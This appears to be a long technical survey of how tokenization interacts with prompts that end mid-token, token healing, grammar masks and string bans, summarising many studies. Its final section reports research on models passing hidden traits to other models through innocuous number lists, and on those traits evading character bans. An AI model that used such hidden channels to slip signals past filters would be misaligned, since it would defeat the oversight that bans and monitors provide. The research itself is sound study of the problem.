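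In GPT-2's vocabulary, the space before a word is normally part of that word's token, but the extra space at the end of the prompt becomes its own token. In the training text, a lone space token almost never came before "one", because the encoder would have used the token " one". The model therefore learned that "one" is very unlikely after a lone space, as is every other word that has a token with a leading space. The toy tokenizer has the same problem. If a prompt ends in "ca", the model should rarely continue with "b", because "cab" was always a single token in training.

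Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) found in *The Art of Prompt Design* that 69% of the 10,000 most common tokens of StableLM, a small open model, were the beginning of a longer token, so a prompt that ends with one of them can end partway through the longer one. For example, 33 longer tokens begin with a colon, including `://`. When a prompt ended in `http:`, only one of five random continuations was a valid link, and the others put a space, a line break or backslashes after the colon. When the prompt ended in `http`, all five were valid, but none used `https`, which is a single token in this vocabulary.

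### Token healing

Lundberg and Ribeiro's remedy, token healing, has four steps:

1. Encode the prompt as usual.
2. Remove the last token and keep a record of its characters.
3. Generate one token, with a mask that allows only tokens beginning with those characters.
4. Continue without that mask.

For the proverb, the software removes the lone space. The most probable token that begins with a space is " one", so the model completes the proverb correctly. The mask also allows the lone space, in case that is the best choice. With healing, four of ten links generated from the prompt ending in `http` began with "https".

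Removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l", and the model continues it as "Hello, worlwide". Healing removes the "l" but leaves " wor", and the most probable next token that begins with "l" is "l" itself, which restores the original prompt. The software would have to remove two tokens to make " world" available. A method based on coverings would find " world" because it considers every token sequence that could produce the prompt.

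### How often words end inside tokens

In English, users can usually avoid the problem by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space, because most tokenizers never merge text from two words into one token. The problem remains when a prompt stops inside a word. For example, after "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B gives the letter g a probability of only 0.002.

That example comes from *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers kinds of text where a prompt that ends with a complete word is more likely to end inside a token. Chinese does not put spaces between words, German joins words into compounds, and program code often has several punctuation marks in a row. The researchers used automatic tools to divide 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 German Wikipedia entries into words, splitting German compounds into their parts. They also used 200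 snippets of code in each of six programming languages and treated the end of every punctuation mark as a boundary. The table shows the percentage of boundaries that fell inside a token.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Code (range over six languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 52.5–68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 50.1–63.6 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 51.3–66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 52.5–68.1 |
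| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 52.5–68.1 |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 51.0–65.7 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 16.2–32.8 |

Having more Chinese tokens did not help: Hunyuan has about ten times as many as Llama 3 but almost the same rate. Xu and colleagues do not explain the two high German rates, which may be an artifact. In a later experiment on other German text, Llama 3's tokenizer produced 513 cases in which a word ended inside a token, only slightly more than Qwen 3's 493.

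The rates for code are high because most tokenizers merge neighbouring punctuation marks. In Python, for example, `):` is often a single token. The table probably understates the problem for code completion, since programmers also pause in the middle of names.

### The repetition experiment

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on models using prompts with only one correct continuation. They gave each model a text, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the beginning of the repetition. This beginning stopped inside a token, either at a word boundary or, for code, after a punctuation mark. For comparison, they used a shorter version that stopped where that token began. The texts were 997 sentences in Chinese and German from a translation dataset and 300 Python exercises. One text could supply several test cases.

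The model always picked its most probable token, and an answer counted as correct if it completed the interrupted token. The last column of the table gives the average fall in log-probability as a factor, assuming natural logarithms.

| Text and model | Correct, prompt ends between tokens | Correct, prompt ends inside a token | Probability of the right token divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Qwen3-32B | 93.9% | 15.4% | 1,800 |
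| Chinese, Hunyuan-4B | 94.0% | 16.4% | 1,100 |
| German, Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 16.4% | 740 |
| German, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4% | 27.1% | 65 |
| German, OLMo2-7B | 85.2% | 22.4% | 38 |
| German, Gemma-3-4B | 96.6% | 17.8% | 480 |
| German, Mistral-Nemo | 89.0% | 17.8% | 63 |
| Code, Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 1,900 |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 5.2% | 930 |
| Code, OLMo2-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 940 |
| Code, Gemma-3-4B | 99.6% | 4.0% | 10 |
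| Code, Mistral-Nemo | 99.8% | 5.0% | 1,000 |

Xu and colleagues summarize the fall in probability as three orders of magnitude. That figure fits the Chinese results and most of the code results, but the fall was smaller in German. Accuracy collapsed everywhere, even for Gemma on code, where the probability fell only tenfold. A small fall in probability can have this effect because a model that always picks its most probable token fails as soon as another token becomes more probable than the right one.

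In one German case, the text contained "Steinstufen" ("stone steps") and the prompt stopped after "Stein". Qwen3-32B continued with "platten", making "Steinplatten" ("stone slabs"). In other cases, models added a space, skipped a character or chose different words with the same meaning. A change of wording is an error in a copying task but might be harmless in ordinary writing, while an extra space or a missing character can break a program.

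The researchers repeated the test with translation from English and with code completion, which are closer to real use but often have several good answers. Accuracy started lower and still fell by at least 30 percentage points for every model. For instance, Qwen3-32B dropped from 51% to 16% on English-to-Chinese translation.

Within model families that came in several sizes, the larger models usually lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly, so an unusual split disrupts their predictions more. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with its finding that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave less probability to noncanonical next tokens than the 1-billion-parameter version. The largest model in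 the table above has 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for much larger ones.

### Healing compared with exact methods

Hayase and colleagues developed ByteSampler, which corrects the problem without guessing how many tokens to remove. It builds a tree of the canonical token sequences in the prompt's covering. These sequences begin with the same tokens and differ only near the end, because later characters can only change how BPE splits a limited stretch of the text before them. ByteSampler picks one sequence according to the model's probabilities, and the model then continues normally.

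Xu and colleagues tested both remedies on the repetition task. These are the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends inside a token, no remedy | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Prompt shortened to end between tokens | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies can outperform the shortened prompt because they keep the characters it leaves out, which gives the model more information. ByteSampler also scored 100% with every other model Xu and colleagues tested it on. Hayase and Liu worked on both papers, so this evaluation of their method was not independent.

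Healing did worst in German, where it reached 83% to 91% depending on the model. The "Steinstufen" example may show why. Qwen's tokenizer puts a boundary after "Ste" when it encodes the whole compound. If it encodes " Stein" on its own as a single token, healing removes that token and then allows only tokens that begin with " Stein". This rules out " Ste", the token the model would normally use. Removing more tokens would not help unless the software also allowed a new token to cover only part of the removed text, as ByteSampler does.

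Hayase and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the model had to predict the next character of ordinary text cut at a random point. They averaged the results across 100,000 samples in each language, using OLMo2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B for Chinese. They measured overhead as the average number of additional tokens the model had to process.

| Method | English accuracy | English cost | Chinese accuracy | Chinese cost |
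|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Healing, one token removed | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| Two tokens removed | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| Four tokens removed | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Removing four tokens worked slightly less well than removing two. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model often rewrites the removed text with an unusual token split, which disturbs its later predictions. The English figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, since most random cuts fall in the middle of a word, where users rarely end a prompt.

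The choice of method also affects longer output. In one test, a Qwen3 model had to finish Python programs from a random point. With no remedy, 56.5% of the programs worked. Healing raised this to between 72% and 74%, depending on how many tokens the software removed, and ByteSampler raised it to 82.4%.

ByteSampler adds almost no time if it corrects only the end of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.84 seconds to write 512 bytes with the correction and 2.85 seconds without it. Generating the whole output byte by byte took 13.7 seconds. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same drawback in their own byte-by-byte method, described in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*. If the average token has four bytes, the model needs four predictions instead of one for the same text.

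ByteSampler is exact in a narrower sense than the method of Vieira and colleagues because it ignores noncanonical tokenizations of the prompt, but in return it is faster. When Hayase and colleagues compared the two on English text, they predicted the next byte equally well once the older method kept at least three candidates. ByteSampler processed 620 bytes per second, while the older method processed 118 with three candidates. The older method also ran out of candidates on about 1.5% of the texts.

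Developers could also address the problem in training. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens that contain several punctuation marks but, according to Xu and colleagues, did not report an experiment that isolates the effect. Lundberg and Ribeiro argue that random splits make a model more robust but leave some of the bias, because the usual tokenization remains the most common.

### Text that software forces into the output

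In most chat applications, special tokens separate the user's message from the model's reply, so the message always ends at a token boundary and the partial token problem does not arise there. Output rules can bring the problem back, because software that forces text into the reply may end that text inside a token.

One way to force text is to write the start of the reply in advance. *Feature request*, by a user of Groq, a company that runs models for developers, gives the example of a reply that begins `def quicksort(values)`. A colon would naturally come next, but the model normally writes the closing bracket and the colon as a single token, `):`. Because the bracket is already there, the model may continue with an arrow and a return type instead.

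Software that enforces a format can create the same boundary in the middle of a reply. When a grammar leaves only one possible continuation, the software can save time by inserting that text without running the model. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, shows how Llama's tokenizer splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`. After "question", the token `":"` includes the opening quotation mark of the value. After "answer", the token is only `":`, because the value is a number. Suppose a schema allows either a string or a number after "question", and the software inserts everything through the colon. The inserted text then ends in `":`, which should make the model less likely to write a string. This is an inference from the tokenization, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

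The source code of llguidance 0.6.26, an older release, addresses this problem by encoding the forced text together with the last token the model wrote, then removing any tokens at the end that might be split differently once more text follows. The next token must begin with the removed characters. In the JSON example, this could let the model choose between `":` and `":"`.

The start of the forced text is harder to repair. If it would normally merge with the model's last token, llguidance keeps that token unchanged and encodes the forced text separately.

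Alternatively, the model can write the forced text itself under a mask, which lets it choose the tokens but requires running it at every step. llguidance does not always allow this choice. If the serving program cannot insert several tokens at once, release 0.6.26 masks everything except the next token of its own encoding. vLLM's *backend guidance* lists inserting forced text as future work. According to a comment in the code, working out the forced bytes should always be possible, but turning them into tokens works only with canonical tokenizers.

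Using a stop string to ban "cab" causes a similar problem. After the software cuts [bc, ab] back to "b" and requests a new continuation, the model is unlikely to continue with "c", because "bc" was a single token in training. The ban therefore makes "bcs" less likely, although the rule allows it. Healing would remove the "b" and let the model generate either "b" or "bc".

### Healing under an output rule

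Healing can make a rule checker fail because the first generated token repeats characters that the checker has already read. Suppose a developer forbids "cab" in the prompt and output combined, and the prompt is "bca", which the toy tokenizer encodes as [bc, a]. After reading the prompt, the checker's automaton is in the state "ca matched". Healing then removes the token a and allows only a, ab or abs as the first generated token.

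The checker has to return to "c matched", its state before the removed token. If it stays in "ca matched" and reads the whole new token, it processes the "a" twice. The table shows the state each token leads to.

| New token | Full text | Checker returns to "c matched" | Checker stays in "ca matched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "bca" | ca matched | nothing matched |
| ab | "bcab" | dead | nothing matched |
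| abs | "bcabs" | dead | nothing matched |

The checker that stays where it is allows both texts that contain "cab", because it has in effect read "bcaab". The same mistake can block permitted text. If the rule forbids "aa" and the prompt ends in a single "a", healing requires a token that begins with "a". The checker would treat that letter as the second "a" and mask every available token.

The checker can also avoid the error by keeping its state from the end of the prompt and reading only the characters that go beyond the removed text. For the token ab, it would read just the b, which leads from "ca matched" to the dead state. This also works when the prompt already ends in a complete "cab", whereas a checker that returned to an earlier state would find that match again and have to ignore it. If the software removes several tokens, it has to count how many removed characters the model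 has yet to restore. ByteSampler needs the same handling, because its last token can also run past the end of the prompt.

These failures follow from the automaton's transition table. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Hayase and colleagues combined healing with output rules, so their experiments do not show how often the failures would occur.

llguidance 0.6.26 reads only the new characters. It stores the characters removed from the prompt, checks that the model's next tokens restore them, and passes only the rest to the grammar parser. The parser never sees the prompt, so the rule covers the output alone. If the prompt is "bca" and the model writes ab, the parser receives "b", and a grammar that forbids "cab" allows it.

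Healing also requires close control over the model. Guidance's *Token healing* describes a version that can remove more than one token, but Guidance supports it only for models run through llama.cpp or Transformers. With other services, developers can follow Lundberg and Ribeiro's advice to end the prompt with a token that isn't the start of any longer token.

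## Experiments on required formats

A required format can make a model choose tokens it otherwise would not, even when the finished text looks normal. An exact mask leaves every tokenization of a valid output available, but some engines block tokens that do not fit neatly into their grammar. A grammar may also reject text it should allow. Both faults can lower the quality of answers. The experiments are hard to compare because asking for a format in the prompt can also lower quality.

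### Tokens that span grammar symbols

In an early demonstration in 2024, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested their system DOMINO with an example in which a model described a person as a JSON object. Without a mask, the model began a field name with a single token that contained both a space and a quotation mark. A JSON grammar treats these as two separate symbols, so a mask that allows only tokens within one symbol blocks this one. With this mask, the model wrote a tab instead and went on to put tabs around the colons. The output was valid JSON, but the model gave many of its tokens a low probability.

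The researchers use the term "bridge tokens" for tokens that cover more than one grammar symbol. They call a constraint "minimally invasive" if the model can still generate every valid output that it could generate from the same prompt without the constraint. An exact mask meets this definition, though it can distort the probabilities of those outputs.

The experiments tested several systems on math word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and on finding names in text (CoNLL-2003). Every prompt, including those for the model without a mask, contained five examples with JSON answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 400 test items.

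| Method | Math, Mistral 7B | Math, Llama 2 13B | Names, Mistral 7B | Names, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 41.5 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 9.0 |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Guidance, flexible spacing | 40.3 | 25.9 | 19.0 | 8.7 |
| llama.cpp | 37.5 | 23.7 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| DOMINO, full search | 41.8 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 9.0 |

DOMINO's 0.3-point gain over the unmasked Mistral model amounts to one question, so the result is a tie. With the fixed template, Mistral answered 28 fewer math questions correctly. Guidance inserts this template's field names and punctuation itself, using its own choice of tokens. Allowing flexible spacing recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the template's spacing and tokens caused the loss, rather than JSON itself. Guidance offers token healing, but it could repair only the points where the template met the model's own text.

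Varying DOMINO's search depth gives a cleaner comparison because the rest of the system stays the same. With the shallowest search, which misses many bridge tokens, Mistral's math accuracy fell to 30.8%. With a search one level deeper, it fell to 10.0%, so allowing more bridge tokens can lower accuracy when others are still missing. Llama 2 scored 0% and 3.6% at these two depths, and 15.7% with the full search. When certain bridge tokens were missing, it could not write a list of more than one object. Without a mask, Llama 2 scored 15.5% in this test but 26.2% in the main one. The paper does not explain the difference, so Llama 2's results are comparable only within each test.

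Bouayad later accepted this diagnosis. What later experiments have questioned is how much of the total loss from structured output comes from the mask.

### The request and the mask

DOMINO's tests could not measure how much asking for JSON lowers accuracy, because every prompt asked for it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the request and the mask separately. They gave six open-weight models questions in math, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Adding a mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

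Most structured answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. The researchers therefore suspect that asking for structure disrupts the model's reasoning. When they let the models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call, the models regained most of the lost accuracy.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three models. The effect of requesting JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Adding the mask then lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B by 1.2 points, gpt-oss-20b by 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3, on the same task and schema.

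Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer. Let Z be the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. The mask divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, which is at most 1. For an answer of T tokens:

p(correct answer, with mask) = p(correct answer, without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

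The right-hand side is never smaller than the unmasked probability, as with any permitted text. But the proof assumes that the reasoning before the answer is fixed and that the mask permits the correct answer as a token sequence. The second assumption can fail with DOMINO's shallow search, which may permit the answer as text but block the tokens the model would use to write it. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask can also change the reasoning.

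Nguyen and colleagues also found gains. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. After reasoning freely, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 86.8% of the time without a mask and 89.9% with one. However, this mask allowed only four-letter answers, which gave the model information about the solution. Rules that gave such information produced more consistent gains than rules about format alone.

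Differences in grading explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software could not extract it from the required format, so a mask could raise the score by fixing the format alone. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken. Grading does not explain Llama's 25-point loss. Given that loss, *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends measuring each model separately. None of the three studies tested whether blocked bridge tokens caused the losses, so they neither contradict DOMINO's result nor show how often the problem occurs in current software.

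Results also differ between commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues requested a format but did not enforce it with a mask. With an XML mask, however, GPT-5.4 nano's math score fell by 59 points. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. In one comparison using the same XML prompt and mask, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model on JSON masks and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

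### Labels with a leading space

Even when a mask allows only a few short answers, the choice of tokens can affect the results. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) asked eight models to rate pairs of texts, for example on how similar they were. It used 4,000 problems from four benchmarks and compared five answer formats, each in digits and in words, with and without a leading space, and with and without a line break before the answer, for a total of 1.28 million ratings. The table shows the average rank correlation with human labels in the basic setting, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

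| Answer format | Smaller models (3–9 billion parameters) | Larger models (14–72 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | 0.197 | 0.274 |
| Real number from 0 to 1 | 0.507 | 0.497 |
| Percentage | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| Yes-or-no value | 0.266 | 0.302 |
| Five-point agreement scale | 0.312 | 0.325 |

In the paper's own figures, real numbers worked best for all but two models, although its text states that they worked best for every model. The largest Qwen model did better with percentages (0.659) than with real numbers (0.609), and the larger Phi model did equally well with real numbers and the agreement scale. Some of the differences between formats are unrelated to tokens because, for instance, a yes-or-no value cannot reproduce a fine-grained ranking.

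The leading space is a better test of tokenization because it leaves the meaning unchanged. Hamilton and Mimno report that adding one improved performance by 5% to 10%. It helped the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models but made little difference to Phi. A line break before the answer helped those three families at least as much, and adding the space after the line break had no significant further effect.

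The researchers suggest that models have learned the tokens with a leading space better than their counterparts without one. In a large sample of web text and other sources, the tokens with a space occurred about 2.5 to 2.7 times as often under the Llama, Gemma and Qwen tokenizers, but only 1.66 times as often under Phi's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal representations of the two versions had an average similarity of 0.37, where 1 means identical directions. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove a causal link.

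*Mind the Gap* (2025) provides evidence for the effect from tests of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The prompt ended in "Answer:", and software compared the probabilities of the option letters. On the MMLU knowledge test, all the models did better when the space was part of the letter's token than when it stood alone at the end of the prompt, but by less than 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain, over 11 points, was for Qwen 2.5 72B on a different test. A lone space at the end of a prompt is a case of the partial token problem, so an improvement is expected. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

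Hamilton and Mimno open with an example in which Llama 3.1 8B rates the similarity of "train" and "underground" differently when the grammar requires a space before the digit. *Mind the Gap* notes that Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it. The digit token is therefore the same in both cases, and only the text before it differs, so a better-learned token cannot explain the example. It also cannot easily explain why a line break before an unchanged label helps.

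### Checkers that reject valid programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) compare the programs a model is likely to write, the programs a language allows and the programs a checker accepts. They call differences among these sets misalignment. If the checker rejects the text itself, better token handling would not make it acceptable. This differs from DOMINO's example, where the grammar allowed the text but the software blocked the token.

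The first experiment tested a checker for TypeScript that enforces data types as the model writes. The checker does not support some valid TypeScript features, including calls to functions defined later in the program. Six models attempted standard programming exercises and, in almost every setting, solved more of them without the checker. At a low sampling temperature, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval exercises without the checker and 72.3% with it.

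In an exercise on counting palindromes, a small Gemma model running without the checker called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The checker blocked that name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens. The checker would have rejected about 23% of the compiling HumanEval programs that this model wrote without it. Training Qwen to write programs that the checker accepts raised its score with the checker to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the checker.

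To control the mismatch, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple language for configuration files. They wrote a complete grammar and then removed one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference over ten runs of 100 tasks.

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
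| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No dotted keys | 48.8 | 41.3 | 63.0 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because that model made many syntax errors without it. It didn't help the largest model, which made almost no syntax errors. A TOML file can express the same content without a space before the equals sign, yet forbidding that space reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%. About 97% of its attempts reached the time or token limit.

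Tokenization may explain why such a small rule did so much damage. If the model normally writes the space and the equals sign as one token, the mask blocks its usual way of ending a key, and the model may keep adding letters instead. This is an inference, since the study does not analyse those outputs. The score also depends on the 60-second limit, which the model reached in 8.3% of attempts even without a grammar. The remedy is to correct the grammar, whatever the mechanism.

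### Masking at word starts and in mid-word

None of these tests directly compares blocking a model's choice of word with blocking the completion of a word it has begun. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tried to do so without imposing a format or changing the prompt. When the model's most probable next token would start a new word, their software masks the most probable candidates, and the model takes the most probable one left. The model then finishes the word freely.

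A comparison experiment reversed the rule, masking tokens only in the middle of words instead of at the start. Both masks blocked the two most probable tokens whenever they applied, and the models answered 100 GSM8K questions. Mid-word masking reduced accuracy to between 0.01 and 0.05 in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.01 with mid-word masking and 0.81 with word-start masking. Yet word-start masking caused the larger drop in probability between the model's first choice and the token it had to use instead.

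The idea is that a model can often rephrase a thought but cannot easily recover after writing half a word. Suppose it writes "multiply" as the tokens "mult" and "iply". If a mask blocks "mult", the model can write "times" instead. But if the mask blocks "iply" after the model has written "mult", the model has to produce a different ending or leave a fragment. The prompt and the questions stay the same, so a misunderstood instruction cannot explain the difference.

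However, the comparison probably overstates the damage from broken words. The software recognizes the start of a word by a marker for the space before it, and Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss numerals. If a tokenizer separates digits from the space before them, the mid-word mask would treat the digits as parts of words, while the word-start mask would not affect them. On a math test, blocking the two most probable digits would often block the right number, so even a model that coped perfectly with broken words would fail. Repeating the test with numerals exempt from both masks would show how much of the gap remains.

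Word-start masking also hurt performance. With only the top candidate blocked, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B still solved 90% of the math problems it had solved before, but Llama-3.1-8B solved only 16%. On Python exercises, nearly every model scored zero, because keywords such as `def` and `return` have no synonyms. When Kamijo and colleagues examined 64 of Llama's failed math answers, they found few simple arithmetic errors. More often the reasoning became incoherent or repetitive. One answer broke 216 into ever longer sums until it reached the length limit.

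## Experiments on banned strings

Banning a string rules out far fewer outputs than requiring a format does, but the model still has to write something where the string would have gone. It may misspell the string, replace it with another word, or use it anyway if the ban is only an instruction.

### Asking the model to avoid a word

An instruction to avoid a word usually contains that word, which can make the model more likely to write it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France. For each prompt, the paper calculated the probability of the expected answer with and without a sentence forbidding it. This probability included several capitalizations of the answer, with and without a leading space, but only the canonical tokenization of each.

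The table groups the prompts by the word's probability before the ban. Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 43.9% |

When the software always picked the most probable token, the model broke the rule on 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The instruction had raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of these failures and in 13% of the cases where the model complied. That is about 410 prompts in total, or one in six.

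Most failures had a different cause. In 40% of all failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the word, and in another 33% it made little difference. Rana suggests naming a category instead, as in "Do not mention any cities", but did not test this. Such an instruction would also forbid every other city. His results come from one model and one-word answers, and a longer reply gives a model more ways to avoid a word.

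*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect across nine open models, with gpt-oss-20b as an exception. The prompts told the model not to mention a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The main measure compares the word's probability after a given amount of added text with its probability after the longest additions. A word that has just appeared in the prompt may be more probable whether or not the prompt forbids it, so this measure is weaker evidence than Rana's comparison of prompts with and without the ban.

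### The balloon effect

A mask works whether or not the model follows instructions. Kim and Choi used masks to study traits that a model reveals without mentioning them. For example, a model told to love snails writes slightly different lists of numbers from a model told nothing, and earlier research found that a second model trained on such lists can pick up the preference. Kim and Choi tested an obvious defence, banning the part of the output that carries the trait, and found that the trait then showed up elsewhere in the output. They call this the balloon effect.

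The experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with 16 traits. Eight traits were a love of a rare animal, and eight were an emotion such as anger. The models received each trait through either the system prompt or fine-tuning. Matched controls had a neutral system prompt or neutral training and answered the same prompts under the same bans. The task was to continue a list in one of six wordless formats: three-digit numbers, punctuation marks, mathematical operators, hexadecimal digits, DNA letters or short lines of code.

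In one series of tests, Kim and Choi banned single characters at single positions. For example, a Qwen model with a love of slugs wrote 8 as the second digit of a number slightly more often than its control did. When they banned 8 in that position, the model overused 3 as the third digit. When they banned that 3 as well, it overused 8 as the third digit. After they banned that too, no character stood out from the noise.

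For traits in the system prompt, 131 of the 192 combinations of trait, format and model had an overused character at the start. In 102 of these, banning that character led to another overused one. The same procedure found no overused character in 24 comparisons between neutral prompts.

Many of the early shifts appeared with every trait, so Kim and Choi also applied the same bans to all eight animal traits in Qwen. The pattern of characters still identified the right animal in 45 of 48 cases, compared with six expected by chance.

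The other series banned all of a format's symbols, such as every digit when the prompt asked for numbers. The model could no longer do the task and often wrote the name of the trait instead. In 240 of 384 cases, the name appeared more often than in the controls. The table shows how many of the 16 names appeared more often in each format.

| Format | Qwen, system prompt | Llama, system prompt | Qwen, fine-tuned | Llama, fine-tuned |
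|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Punctuation | 0 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Operators | 0 | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Hexadecimal | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| DNA letters | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| Code | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

These counts include weak effects, since a name could qualify by making up 0.1% of list items. The effects varied widely in strength. In a related test with other traits, when Qwen's system prompt was about ice, 93.8% of the items it wrote were words related to ice. Within a format, names the model was already more likely to write generally appeared more often.

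Kim and Choi then banned each name that appeared, and after that its first three letters. These are the results for Qwen with a love of snails when prompted for numbers.

| Banned | Examples of output | What the model wrote in excess | Share of list items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit | Snail | the name | 1.9% |
| Digits and "snail" | snai, snayl | fragments of the name | 2.6% |
| Digits and "sna" | snill, snoo, snip | words beginning with "sn" | 2.4% |

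The results were similar for the other rare animals. When Kim and Choi banned the name, fragments usually made up for 70% to 100% of the lost occurrences. When they banned the first three letters, 67% to 91% of the excess in fragments reappeared as two-letter beginnings. Words with related meanings made up for at most 2%, although Qwen sometimes described the snail in Chinese as spiral, slow and soft.

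### Tokens or a narrow rule?

Kim and Choi's masks tracked characters, so these shifts are unlikely to have come from leaks like those in the token bans on "cab". Before each step, the software worked out where every character of a candidate token would fall in the list. It masked the token if any character would break the ban, even if the token ran from one list item into the next. This matters for Llama, whose tokens can hold three digits. The name bans likewise covered names spelled across several tokens.

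The bans on whole formats failed in at most 0.064% of list items, far too few to explain the results. Kim and Choi do not give a failure rate for the name bans, but "snai" and "snill" do not contain "snail", so these outputs reveal gaps in the bans' specification. An early test had a similar gap. It banned only the digits 0 to 9, and the models wrote circled numbers, superscripts and fractions instead. The later bans covered numerals in every script and tokens that held only part of a character.

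Token boundaries may still have influenced which fragments appeared. A mask on "snail" removes only the token that would complete the name, so some fragments may be unfinished attempts at it. Subtracting the controls would not remove this effect, because they rarely begin the name. Backtracking to the start of the name would help distinguish the two explanations, but Kim and Choi did not test it.

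The model can get around the ban without detecting it or intending to. At each step, a mask leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens unchanged. A system prompt about snails raises the probability of many tokens, so if the software removes the most probable one, others that the prompt made more likely remain.

Fine-tuned traits produced no overused characters in any of the 144 combinations tested, but their names appeared in 136 of 192 cases, compared with 104 for traits in the system prompt. Fine-tuning had mainly raised the probability of the first token of the name, such as "qu" for "quoll", so the tokenizer largely determined the substitutes. With "quoll" banned, Qwen wrote "quinoa", "quell" and "queso", and with "chub" banned it wrote "chum" and "ch ub". When the first token was also unavailable, the models wrote unrelated words such as "moon" and "error". A token ban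 can therefore stop a trait that depends on a single token, but banning "qu" would also block many ordinary words.

Bans also reduced how much of a trait a second model learned from the first model's text, though they did not remove the trait from that text. Kim and Choi trained models on number lists written by Qwen when it had a preference for ravens or snails. Banning four character positions cut the measured transfer of the preference to 64% of its original size, and banning 14 cut it to 26%. Kim and Choi tested only one pair of animals, and both main models are small.

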